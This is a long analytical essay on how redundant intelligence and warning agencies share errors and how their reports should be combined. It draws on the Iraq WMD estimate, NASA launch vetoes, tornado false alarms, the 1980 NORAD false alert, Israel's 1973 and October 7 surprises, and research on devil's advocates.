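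The judgment on biological weapons depended mainly on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. He claimed that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and would not let the Americans do so, but it passed on what he said. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) distributed almost 100 of his reports. The estimate cited three other sources for the mobile laboratories, but each had supplied only one report. The DIA had already declared one of the three a fabricator but had failed to withdraw his report, so analysts kept using it.

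Several offices had a chance to check Curveball properly, but none did, and each had a reason to think that another had dealt with the problem or would. This looks much like Sagan's shirking. The DIA's collectors thought they were only a "conduit" and that analysts should decide whether to believe him. The analysts could judge whether his story was technically plausible, but not whether he had really seen what he described. A CIA division chief heard from the foreign service that Curveball might be a fabricator, but at first thought this unimportant because he assumed the case had other support.

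Agreement among agencies adds little evidence when they all rely on the same informant. Suppose each informant is right 70 percent of the time, and a claim is as likely to be true as false before anyone reports on it. The claim is about 99 percent likely to be true if five informants make it independently, but only 70 percent likely if five agencies repeat it from one informant.

The mistake about biological weapons also affected judgments about chemical weapons. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think Iraq's chemical program was small. Curveball's reports turned them away from that view, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons would probably be hiding chemical ones too.

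The nuclear judgment depended mostly on aluminum tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. The CIA and the DIA thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for bombs. The NSA and the agency that studies satellite images agreed. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories had experience with centrifuges, thought the tubes were more likely for ordinary rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau sided with it. Investigators concluded after the war that the tubes were for rockets.

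The agencies in the majority also shared a source of error in this case. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the supposed experts on conventional weapons, had told them that the tubes were highly unlikely to be for rockets. But its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rockets, which matched the tubes exactly. The Department of Energy had published those dimensions in August 2001. When a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the agency refused because it had already decided what the tubes were for.

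Air Force intelligence dissented on another question, the purpose of Iraq's small drones. Most of the agencies thought the drones were probably for spreading biological agents, but the Air Force, which knew more about aircraft, thought they were mainly for reconnaissance. Postwar investigators found no evidence that Iraq had intended to use them for attacks like those the majority feared.

These dissents support the case for separate agencies with expertise of their own. The State Department's bureau also kept analysts on one subject for longer than most other agencies did. The dissents that the WMD Commission discusses were about the nuclear program and the drones. It discusses none about the mobile laboratories, on which no agency had a good source of its own. Still, any study of a case in which the majority was wrong will make dissenters look good. To judge how much weight their views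 deserve, one would also have to count the times they objected and were wrong.

Despite its expertise, the Department of Energy shared some of the other agencies' errors. It rejected the main evidence for a nuclear program but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding one, partly because of a report that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. The documents behind that report were forged. One of the department's analysts later said it "didn't want to come out before the war" with the opposite view. The Arms Control Association notes that the WMD Commission found no evidence of political pressure on analysts, but did find an environment that discouraged them from questioning the conventional wisdom. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the overall nuclear judgment.

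Nearly all the agencies also remembered underestimating Iraq's weapons before the 1991 Gulf War. They were determined not to be fooled again, so when they found no weapons, they took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well. The WMD Commission contrasted this with the period before September 11, when the agencies had not put their separate clues together. On Iraq, the commission wrote, "most analysts were thinking the same thing."

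### What makes agencies independent

Having its own evidence seems to matter most in whether an agency avoids repeating another's mistakes. After UN inspectors returned to Iraq, the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the tubes were likely for rockets. It recognized the Niger documents as forgeries as soon as it received them, from errors such as a date that fell on the wrong day of the week. The agency was outside the American government and could send its own people to look. By contrast, an American official told the WMD Commission that five agencies had each written a paper from the same raw report on terrorism. All five papers reached the same conclusion, and policymakers had to read every one to look for small differences.

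Agencies should still share evidence with each other. CIA officers knew about several problems with Curveball, but the agency did not tell analysts elsewhere, who had his reports without the reasons to doubt them. Sharing more would have made their errors less alike. Agencies need to share a source's weaknesses along with its claims, and at least one agency should have another way to check the claims.

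Different methods can help when new evidence is unavailable. One agency could ask whether the tubes would work in a centrifuge, while another could start with Iraq's known rockets and look for a match. Because separately designed parts may share weaknesses, engineers look for ways the parts could fail together and change the design. Knight and Leveson suggested that programmers might need to do the same.

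Having different staff protects against shared mistakes less than it appears to, since students at universities on opposite sides of the country made the same errors. A new agency that hires from the old ones may inherit their assumptions. People with different training are more useful, but only if they know enough about the subject to notice what the others have missed.

The agencies also need superiors with different interests. An agency with its own laboratories may still keep quiet if disagreeing would embarrass its department. Reporting to different departments helps only partly, because the department heads all serve the same president. Congress, foreign allies or an international body can check the agencies from outside, although they may rely on the same informant as the agencies.

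The WMD Commission wanted agencies to compete in analyzing threats but to coordinate how they delivered warnings. The coordinated message should preserve disagreements and make clear when several agencies rely on the same source.

Nobody knows what share of warning agencies' misses have a common cause. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot establish independence when failures are extremely rare. Surprise attacks present the same difficulty. If all three of a group of agencies miss the same attack 5.3 percent of the time, there is still about a one in three chance that a record of 20 attacks would contain no shared miss.

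Governments can learn more from exercises. Nuclear plants already stage mock attacks with equipment like that used in laser tag, and Bunn proposed using these attacks to measure how guards perform in groups of different sizes. In a similar exercise, warning agencies could separately analyze disguised evidence from old crises, including some that ended peacefully. Bunn acknowledged that people behave differently when they know they are being tested, so shirking might not show up. But if agencies repeatedly made the same mistakes on the same cases, that would be good evidence that they were not independent, and they could look for the cause before a real attack.

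## Missed warnings, false alarms and the rule for combining reports

Agencies that make different mistakes will sometimes disagree, so a government needs a rule for combining their reports to decide whether to issue a warning. In most of the calculations so far, any one agency could raise the alarm. That rule misses the fewest disasters, but it passes on every agency's false alarms. Changing the rule can make more difference than adding an agency.

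### Any, most or all

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a disaster each year, and a warning body catches 80 percent of disasters and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of quiet years. In 1,000 years it would catch 8 disasters out of 10 but raise about 50 false alarms, so only 13.9 percent of its alarms would be real. Most of its alarms would be false, even with a 5 percent error rate, because there are 99 quiet years for every disaster.

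The rarer the disaster, the larger the share of alarms that are false. If the disaster came once in 1,000 years on average, and the body were equally skilled, only 1.6 percent of its alarms would be real. If it came once in ten years, the figure would be 64 percent. Two equally skilled bodies can therefore have very different reputations because one watches for a rarer danger.

Now suppose the government has three such bodies, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least k out of n bodies warn is

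h = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, added up from j = k to j = n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j bodies out of n, and p is the chance that each one warns: 0.8 if a disaster is coming and 0.05 if it is not.

| Who must warn | Disasters caught | Quiet years with a false alarm | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body working alone | 80% | 5% | 13.9% |
| Any one of three | 99.2% | 14.3% | 6.6% |
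| At least two of three | 89.6% | 0.7% | 56% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.01% | 98% |

The same three bodies can catch anywhere from half of all disasters to nearly all of them, depending on the rule. Under the majority rule, they miss about half as many disasters as a single body and raise about a seventh as many false alarms, because the majority is wrong only when at least two bodies are wrong in the same year. Adding two more bodies and still requiring a majority would raise the share of disasters caught from 89.6 to 94.2 percent. If any two of those five could raise the alarm, they would catch 99.3 percent of disasters and raise false alarms in 2.3 percent of quiet years. Both error rates would be lower than if any one of three bodies could raise the alarm.

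The majority's advantage shrinks when bodies share errors, because a single cause can make two or more of them wrong at once. If a quarter of each body's misses and a quarter of its false alarms come from causes that affect all three, the majority catches about 89 percent of disasters and raises a false alarm in 1.7 percent of quiet years. Only 35 percent of its alarms are then real, compared with 56 percent when the bodies' errors are independent.

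Majority rule also gives a weak body's vote as much weight as a strong one's. Suppose one body catches 95 percent of disasters and raises false alarms in 1 percent of quiet years, while two weaker ones each catch 60 percent and raise false alarms in 10 percent. Majority rule among the three catches only 82 percent and raises slightly more false alarms than the best body alone. Something like this happened with Iraq's aluminum tubes, when the Department of Energy knew more about centrifuges than the agencies that outnumbered it.

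### What a false alarm costs

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compared the two extreme rules mathematically in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, a paper on how economies choose investment projects. In what they called a hierarchy, one bureau screens each project and passes those it likes to a higher bureau, so both must approve. In a polyarchy, a project that one firm rejects can go to another, so one approval is enough. These are the engineers' series and parallel arrangements, applied to judgments. The polyarchy accepts more good projects than the hierarchy, but also more bad ones.

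In a polyarchy, any warning body can raise the alarm, while in a hierarchy all of them must agree. A hierarchy takes less work because the second body has to act only when the first is worried, which in the example is less than 6 percent of years. But the second body never looks at the years the first thought were safe, so it can remove false alarms but cannot catch disasters the first missed. Adding a layer of review to a warning system therefore won't help a government prevent surprises.

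In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) added committees in which everyone judges every project and some fixed number must approve. The best number depends on how common good projects are and on how much each error costs. For warning, the question is what to do when one, two or three bodies warn and the rest stay silent:

| Bodies that warn, out of three | Chance that a disaster is coming | Responding is worthwhile if it saves at least this many times the cost of a false alarm |
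|---|---|---|
| One | 0.7% | 140 |
| Two | 35% | 1.8 |
| Three | 98% | 0.02 |

When only one of the three bodies warns, a disaster is slightly less likely than the usual 1 percent, because the other two would probably have noticed a real one. The majority rule is best if responding to a real disaster prevents between about 2 and 140 times as much loss as a false alarm causes. Above 140 times, the government should act on any single warning.

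The threshold for acting should fall as disaster becomes more likely. Sah and Stiglitz found that a polyarchy does relatively better when more of the available projects are good, which in warning corresponds to disasters being more likely. If a crisis raised the chance of attack from 1 to 10 percent, a single warning would be worth acting on at a ratio of about 13 instead of 140. The number of warnings a government requires should rise with the number of bodies, but more slowly. At a ratio of 100, a government should require two warnings whether it has three bodies or five.

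These results assume that the rule does not change how the bodies behave, but Sah and Stiglitz acknowledged that in general it would. A body that can set off a national alarm by itself may demand stronger evidence before it warns, while one whose warning counts only if two others agree may warn more freely and rely on them to check the evidence. Both reactions would make the rules differ less in practice than in the table.

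American missile warning uses different standards for errors with different consequences. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, describes a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces. For short-range missiles fired at troops overseas, the instruction puts speed first and permits more false reports. For an attack that might lead the president to use nuclear weapons, it allows "little room for error." Soldiers who take cover after a false report lose a few minutes, while a false alarm about a nuclear attack could start a war. But missing a real nuclear attack would also be catastrophic, so the government needs better reports and cannot rely only on requiring more of them.

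### Vetoes at NASA

Landau's argument for redundancy was mainly about preventing one kind of failure. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, the political scientist Heimann (1993) extended it to both kinds of error and applied it to NASA before and after the loss of Challenger. NASA could launch a shuttle that was going to fail or ground one that would have flown safely.

Warning offices can miss a danger or raise a false alarm, so advice to add a backup is ambiguous unless it says how their reports will be combined. If three NASA offices must all approve a launch, any one of them can stop it, which makes them a hierarchy for launching and a polyarchy for warning. Suppose each office independently objects to 80 percent of unsafe launches and 5 percent of safe ones. If one objection is enough to stop a launch, only 0.8 percent of unsafe launches go ahead, but NASA holds up 14.3 percent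 of safe ones. If it takes two objections, NASA holds up only 0.7 percent of safe launches but lets 10.4 percent of unsafe ones go ahead. If NASA instead adds an office that can approve a launch when another refuses, flights will leave on time more often but also fail more often.

An agency with a busy schedule will be tempted to weaken its vetoes, because a veto causes a visible delay and nobody can be sure that the canceled flight would have ended in disaster. The Challenger engineers, who were the most worried, had no veto and had to persuade managers, even though the rule gave every office a say. In a later book, Heimann also tested the theory on the Food and Drug Administration, which can err by approving a harmful drug or by holding back a useful one.

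The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained the Challenger disaster differently, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts. In what she called the "normalization of deviance," people who repeatedly see a warning sign without a disaster come to treat it as normal. If everyone with a veto has come to accept the same risk, nobody will use their veto. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam from the fuel tank struck its wing, and the investigators' findings resembled those about Challenger. Heimann's theory explains which errors a structure lets through when its offices judge separately, but Vaughan's evidence is a reason to doubt that NASA's offices judged separately.

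### Do people stop listening?

Letting any one body issue a warning catches 99.2 percent of disasters, but the warnings prevent harm only if people respond to them. If this rule's many false alarms make people about a tenth less likely to respond than they would be under the majority rule, it prevents no more disasters than the majority rule.

The best-studied case is tornado warnings in the United States, where forecasters issue many warnings and can check each one against what happened. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado followed. With other factors held constant, areas where the ratio was one standard deviation higher had 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. Longer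 notice reduced casualties by about as much as false alarms increased them, so they thought the National Weather Service could not save lives by catching more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms.

But they counted casualties and did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) asked residents of the southeastern United States how they responded to warnings. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county nor the number of warnings there predicted whether that person took protective action. People's beliefs about the ratio were unrelated to the actual ratio. Oddly, those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

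People are unlikely to grow complacent about a false-alarm rate they have not noticed, so the survey is evidence against complacency, the simplest explanation of the deaths. Perhaps areas with many false alarms have tornadoes that are harder to forecast and more dangerous for other reasons. But survey answers about how people respond to tornadoes are weaker evidence than death counts.

Experiments can vary the number of false alarms directly. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants watched for road hazards with the help of warning sounds that were sometimes wrong. When the errors included false alarms as well as misses, participants ignored the sounds, even when the system was fairly reliable. Some earlier driving simulator studies found that false alarms made drivers less likely to comply, while others found that compliance stayed about the same. One found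 a benefit, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

People who lose trust in an alarm may also respond late instead of not at all. In Carnation, a town in Washington State, a warning siren repeatedly went off by mistake. One resident told Nautilus that if it sounded again she would wait to find out whether the danger was real, although she thought waiting was probably wrong. Another drove to the evacuation site every time. Two residents are too few to generalize from, but waiting could be fatal, and a survey that records only whether people respond would not detect the delay.

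The Weather Service has treated false alarms as a serious problem. In 2011, a year of deadly tornadoes, almost 80 percent of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false, slightly better than the 86 percent for the single body in the example. The title of the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes the effects of cutting false alarms. According to IDA, a research institute that evaluated the warnings, the service met its target for false alarms in 9 of 12 years.

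Officials themselves may suffer more for a miss than for a false alarm. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts the 1976–77 evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière, which people later judged justified although no eruption followed, with the failures to warn at Ontake in Japan in 2014 and Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019, which drew lasting criticism. It suggests presenting an alert as a sign of higher risk instead of a prediction that can turn out false. In the example, two warnings out of three mean a 35 percent chance of disaster and three mean 98 percent, so an alert that included the chance would give the public much more information than a simple "yes."

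Evidence about residents applies only loosely to presidents, who risk far more by acting on a doubtful warning than someone who shelters in a basement for half an hour. But a leader will hear far fewer false alarms than someone in Birmingham does. Even under the any-one rule, the bodies in the example would raise a false alarm about once every seven years, and many leaders would leave office before the second. Nobody has measured how much such rare false alarms reduce a government's response. A reduction of only about 10 percent would cancel the advantage of letting any one body warn, and that possibility is a good reason to prefer a majority rule unless a miss would be extraordinarily harmful.

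### Someone has to count

If one warning is enough, each body can go straight to the president. Under any other rule, someone has to receive all the reports and count them, so even a system of rival bodies needs a small central function. That function can fail, as von Neumann's vote-counting device can. If the recipient loses one combined warning in ten, the majority rule catches 80.6 percent of disasters, hardly more than a single body catches by reporting directly.

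The American missile warning system dealt with this by sending data to several recipients. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how it worked. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars then tracked the missile. Because the two methods relied on different physical effects, something that caused a false reading in one might not cause one in the other. The satellites and the main radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to four command posts. One of the four, NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command, also sent its own analysis to the other three.

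On June 3, 1980, displays at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled U.S. bombers, showed missiles coming from submarines. The duty officer ordered crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. A faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment was randomly replacing zeros with twos in messages that reported the number of incoming missiles. Within minutes the command posts concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and displays at different posts showed different attacks. If only one post had received NORAD's messages and had relied on them alone, it would have had nothing to compare them with.

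The system also used a different standard for each response. In the 18 months to the end of June 1980, the command posts held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America but only four of the next kind, which brought in more senior officers. They had never held the last kind, which included the president. Starting a bomber's engines needlessly does far less harm than losing the bomber on the ground, so the duty officer could act on one indication. After the June incidents, the Air Force told the duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own data first, under most conditions, which in effect raised the requirement from one report to two.

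China may be moving away from separate checks. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* reports Chinese interest in fusing data from different kinds of sensors and optimism that AI can tell real alarms from false ones. Fusing the data could produce a better judgment than counting yes-or-no reports because it uses signs too weak for any single sensor to report. But fusion removes the disagreement between sources that can expose a fault.

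Advocates of consolidation think the recipient of warnings needs the power to do more than count them. The 9/11 Commission complained that the center with the main responsibility for analyzing terrorism had no authority over operations, and argued that analysis should also guide what agencies collect next. The advocates have a point, because the worked example treats silence as a judgment that no disaster is coming, when in practice a silent agency may not have looked. A recipient with one warning and two silences has to be able to find out whether the silent agencies looked, and to make them look if they didn't.

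Giving someone that job does not settle who controls the channel to the president. Two years after Congress created the Director of National Intelligence, Amy Zegart complained in *Not so smart intelligence*, published in the Los Angeles Times, that the director's office was fighting over who would brief the president.

Pluralists, who favor several bodies, would limit the recipient to collecting reports, asking questions about them and passing on the count along with any dissent. A recipient who also controls budgets and promotions at the bodies can get three of them to vote as one. Hart and Goldwater took something from both sides. They wanted one commander, rather than the four Air Force commands that then shared the work, to manage the money and equipment for missile warning. But they wanted the job of judging whether an attack was under way kept separate from the job of responding to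 it. Everyone they asked agreed with that separation, though they admitted that almost no one had formally studied it.

The recipient of the warnings should have the power to demand an answer from every warning body, but should not choose how many warnings are enough to act on. Officials guard against whichever error they expect to be blamed for, a missed warning or a false alarm, so political leaders should set the number in advance, based on how much each error would harm the country.

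They should also set a deadline. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, lists the need for timely decisions among the reasons people make mistakes. If one body warns today, the other two need a week to finish their analysis, and the attack is three days away, a majority rule will not produce a warning in time, even if all three would eventually have agreed. The rule therefore has to specify whether a body that misses the deadline counts as a vote against warning or is left out of the count.

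## Whether leaders act on dissenting warnings

Supporters of duplication expect rival agencies to bring leaders the disagreements that a single hierarchy would settle before they reached the top. Israel's experience is the best test of that claim. Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in October 1973, when one organization dominated its national intelligence estimates. Israel then tried to create rivals to that organization and an official dissenter within it. Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, still surprised Israel in October 2023.

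### One estimator and a plan for several

Israel's government has long relied on military intelligence, or Aman, to judge whether war is coming. Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning*, calls Aman the "national estimator." The other main agencies, the Mossad abroad and the Shin Bet at home, concentrate on operations, and nobody has the job of combining their analysis with Aman's. In 1963 the Yadin-Sherf commission proposed building up the foreign ministry's research department as a counterweight and giving the prime minister an intelligence adviser, but the next prime minister largely ignored these proposals.

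In 1973 Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence (Aman), thought Egypt would not attack before it had a stronger air force, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Many of his own people disagreed, and *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026) quotes Uri Bar-Joseph as saying that Zeira ignored many warnings from inside Aman. The head of the Mossad, Zvi Zamir, also gave the government a correct warning, but Aman's opinion counted for more. Leaders did discuss the danger urgently on the eve of the war, and by the last day many thought an attack might be imminent.

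The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, named Aman's dominance as a primary cause. According to Roll, it wanted Aman to concentrate on military questions, the foreign ministry to analyze diplomacy and politics, and the Mossad to have its own analysis unit. It also revived the idea of giving the prime minister an adviser from outside the military. Oren, in *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis*, points out that the Americans had drawn the opposite lesson from Pearl Harbor, that their separate agencies needed to be integrated.

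Most of these reforms did not last. Zamir blamed Aman's resistance and cabinet politics. The ministers of defense and foreign affairs did not want Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin to gain so much authority over intelligence, and Rabin did not think the matter worth a quarrel. The intelligence system became somewhat more plural over the years, but later panels still made similar proposals. In 2004 a parliamentary inquiry recommended that the Mossad take over political intelligence from Aman. Israel never fully carried out the Agranat plan, so the country's second surprise was not a fair test of the plan.

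### The official dissenter

One reform that survived was a department inside Aman whose job is to challenge Aman's own analysis. Israelis call it Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase for the opposite view. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of a 2023 book on the department, describes its central difficulty as unsettling colleagues without alienating them. If the department's staff are too aggressive, the analysts stop cooperating and the staff lose touch with current work. The book recommends mixing confrontation with conversation.

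The book also finds that the department works best when Aman's chief trusts its head. This is a serious weakness, because the department is meant to guard against a chief like Zeira, who can be most certain when he is wrong. Attempts to set up similar departments in the Mossad, in the Shin Bet and for all the agencies together had little success, so Israel's main official source of dissent remained inside the organization it was supposed to challenge.

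The book's standard for judging the department is whether it makes analysts compete over interpretations, not whether its own forecasts come true. This is fair to people whose job is to argue the other side, but it makes the department hard to evaluate, because the department can meet the standard without changing any decisions.

### Who warned before October 7

On October 7, 2023, thousands of attackers led by Hamas crossed from Gaza into Israel at more than 100 points. They killed about 1,200 people and took more than 200 hostages. Israeli intelligence had first found a plan for such an attack in 2018 and obtained a more detailed version, which Israelis called "Jericho Wall," in May 2022.

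The military and the Shin Bet published summaries of their own inquiries in early 2025. The military found that for many years nobody had challenged its assessment of Hamas or discussed the question "what if we're wrong?", DW reports. The Shin Bet concluded that it had not treated the plan as an "actionable threat," according to Arab News.

Both organizations were investigating themselves, but their admissions went against their interest. Much less is known for certain about the individual warnings, which are known mainly through the press. People who warned have good reason to tell reporters about it, while the officers who dismissed them have good reason to stay silent.

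The best-known warning came from a noncommissioned officer in Unit 8200, the part of Aman that intercepts communications. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) collects accounts of it, mostly from newspapers. In July 2023 she reported that elite Hamas battalions were drilling twice a week, apparently to seize Israeli communities near the border. "This is preparation for the real thing," she wrote. The intelligence officer of the Gaza Division, the army unit responsible for that border, told her the scenario was imaginary. According to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*, she tried again in late September, but he put off the discussion until after the Sukkot holidays, and Hamas attacked as they were ending.

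She had some support, although accounts differ on how much. Hanauer and Connell describe many junior analysts and border sentries raising the alarm. Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reports testimony to a military panel under the retired general Roni Numa that only two or three fairly junior noncommissioned officers insisted Hamas could carry out the plan. The two accounts may be compatible, because a sentry could report suspicious drills without knowing that the plan existed.

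Other warnings seem to have stopped low in the chain of command. Kan, Israel's public broadcaster, reported that a Unit 8200 document circulated in the Gaza Division on September 19 described Hamas plans to raid bases and communities and take up to 250 hostages. Senior officers apparently ignored it (Nordot, 2024). Sentries reported Hamas fighters rehearsing attacks on a model tank and observation posts. Hanauer and Connell also recount a press report that the Shin Bet received a tip from a source in Gaza, judged it unimportant and did not pass it to superiors.

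If a warning has to pass through three officers, and each forwards an unwelcome warning half the time, only 12.5 percent of unwelcome warnings reach the top. Adding a second, separate chain of the same length would raise that to about 23 percent, while a single chain with only one officer would deliver half. An agency that wants dissent to reach its chief may therefore gain more from shortening the route than from adding a second one.

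One dissenter did have a direct way to reach decision-makers. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* cites a Channel 12 report that the head of Aman's devil's advocate unit warned four times in the weeks before the attack. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because it feared closer ties between Israel and Saudi Arabia and a recovery by the Palestinian Authority, its rival. He made this argument in notes on September 21 and 26, at an annual assessment session, and at a debate before Aman's chief. He later wrote that the notes went to all the decision-makers in the military and the government.

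The devil's advocate's account comes from a letter he wrote two months after the attack, so it needs checking against the distribution lists and minutes. He seems to have made a general argument about Hamas's motives without saying that it would send thousands of people across the border, so a leader could have accepted the argument and prepared for rockets. He had access to leaders, which the noncommissioned officer with specific evidence mostly lacked. Nothing published so far shows that anyone presented his argument and the officer's evidence together to a senior decision-maker.

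Some official challengers largely shared the main view. Shortly before the attack, the military set up "red teams," groups assigned to test its assumptions, and asked them whether Hamas was deterred. Ynetnews reports that in late September the teams largely agreed with the prevailing view that the Hamas leader, Yahya Sinwar, did not want to escalate. A leader who asked for an independent check that month could have been reassured.

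### How far up the evidence went

The military's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, says he did not know about Jericho Wall before the attack. Ynetnews reports that he first heard of it two weeks into the war, although he had earlier headed both Aman and the Southern Command, which covers Gaza. Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan*, which describes a classified inquiry, reports that the head of the Operations Division had not been briefed on Jericho Wall either. If those accounts are right, two of the people best placed to act had no chance to reject the most important evidence.

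Testimony to Numa's panel indicated that several officers who reviewed the plan in the last year before the attack were not told that its core dated from 2018. People familiar with the discussions told Ynetnews that Southern Command might have asked for more troops on the border if its commanders had known how long Hamas had been developing the plan. That judgment was made in hindsight, but it suggests that the military failed to share information internally, a problem that would have been easier to fix than Israel's whole system of agencies.

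What Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu knew is still in dispute. In a Hebrew-language investigation for ynet, Bergman and Robovitch (2026) challenge his 55-page account. They report that the plan did reach him, and that the Mossad had judged Hamas not to be deterred. If they are right about the Mossad, an agency outside Aman disagreed with the central assumption, which is what advocates of several agencies hope for. But believing that Hamas was undeterred is not the same as warning of an attack, and the Mossad has since admitted that October 7 surprised it too. Israeli media also reported that Egypt's intelligence chief had personally warned Netanyahu. An American congressman supported these reports, but Netanyahu's office denied them.

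Signs of an attack were clearer on the night it happened. From the evening of October 5, Hamas members gradually activated 45 Israeli SIM cards so that their phones would work inside Israel. The Shin Bet warned in a message that this and other signs "could point to Hamas offensive activity." But Michigan Public (2025) reports that Shin Bet agents discounted the cards because Hamas had activated about as many a year earlier. At 4:30 a.m. the Shin Bet's chief briefed his deputies and the agency sent a team south, but this response was far too little.

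Some officials had reasons for caution besides disbelief. Israel Hayom (2026) reports that the head of Southern Command wanted to avoid exposing intelligence sources, and that the Shin Bet in particular worried about a miscalculation. A more forceful warning could therefore have seemed risky even to someone who took the signs seriously. An Aman investigation later found that officers had explained Hamas's behavior as an exercise or a reaction to Israel's own movements. They tried to find out more but never formed a clear picture. JNS reports that the military's inquiry also found that no part of the intelligence system made a structured assessment that night.

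Two Israeli agencies watched Gaza, but neither was clearly responsible for the final judgment. Israel Hayom (2025) reports that the Shin Bet's inquiry blamed, among other causes, an unclear division of responsibility with the military for warning of war. According to Al-Quds, the inquiry concluded that the military should have been responsible for warning of war and the Shin Bet for warning of operations on the border. That division would be hard to apply because a small raid and a large invasion can look much the same until the attackers cross, and neither agency will warn if each decides that the signs fall under the other's responsibility.

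These findings are not final. Israel National News reports that another panel, under the retired general Sami Turgeman, reviewed 25 of the military's investigations. Numa said in July 2026 that his own inquiry was still under way and that the military had "failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas," according to the same outlet. Numa's panel can investigate officers but not political leaders, so it cannot determine whether a minister received a warning and disregarded it.

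### The American attempts

Two days before the 1973 war, the American intelligence agencies judged in their joint watch report that a major outbreak of fighting was unlikely. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wrote to Kissinger that month that the agencies needed an "automatic challenge" to their consensus, and his staff spent most of the next year working out how to create one.

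The staff interviewed current and former intelligence managers, most of whom disliked the idea. The managers thought analysts should argue out their differences while writing a paper, and that a person assigned to object would drift toward extreme positions. One senior officer asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a second opinion that the agencies did not believe. George Carver, who supervised the national intelligence officers, objected that majorities are sometimes wrong but not always. The staff noticed that managers were most willing to accept the proposals least likely to change anything.

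In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson sent Colby a compromise under which a senior officer would argue the dissenting case, but normally only for estimates that were unusually important or controversial, or that would do serious harm if wrong. There is no record that Colby acted on it. The CIA set up a small "Red Cell" within days of September 11, 2001, to produce unconventional analysis, and the Defense Intelligence Agency created a devil's advocate. A year later both agencies still endorsed the mistaken estimate on Iraq's weapons, so having an official dissenter is evidently not enough.

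Colby also resisted a more ambitious proposal, made in 1975 by a board of outside advisers to the president, for a rival analysis of Soviet nuclear forces. His successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to it in 1976. The CIA's analysts became Team A, and three groups of outsiders given the same task became the Team Bs. The two that studied air defense and missile accuracy worked constructively and without publicity. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives. It produced a long attack on the CIA's analysts, and someone leaked it to the press.

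This Team B got attention easily. It suited opponents of détente, the policy of easing tensions with the Soviet Union, and gave them an official document to cite. But it was wrong about important Soviet capabilities. It expected the Soviets to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had about 235. It found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, yet suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway. The Iraq analysts later reasoned in much the same way about weapons they could not find.

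The example complicates the case for duplication. Leaders may listen to a rival group because it tells them what they already want to hear, and ignore a more accurate dissenter who has no political allies. The WMD Commission still wanted groups devoted to contrary analysis, but it warned that they should not always argue for the harder line, as it thought Team B had. The two less prominent teams show that outside challengers can do useful work on a narrow question that evidence can answer, whereas questions about a country's ultimate objectives leave much more room for ideology.

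### Assigned and sincere dissent

*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, a 2001 paper by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, tested whether a person told to disagree helps a group as much as one who means it. Some groups had a member who sincerely held a minority opinion. Others had a devil's advocate, and three versions of this setup differed in what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. Groups with the sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups in any of the three versions. In a related study from the same year, listening to a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the opinion they already had.

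A later experiment with experienced participants had a similar result, though it was not an exact replication. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups everyone favored the same option beforehand, and in others one person favored a different option. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their first choice.

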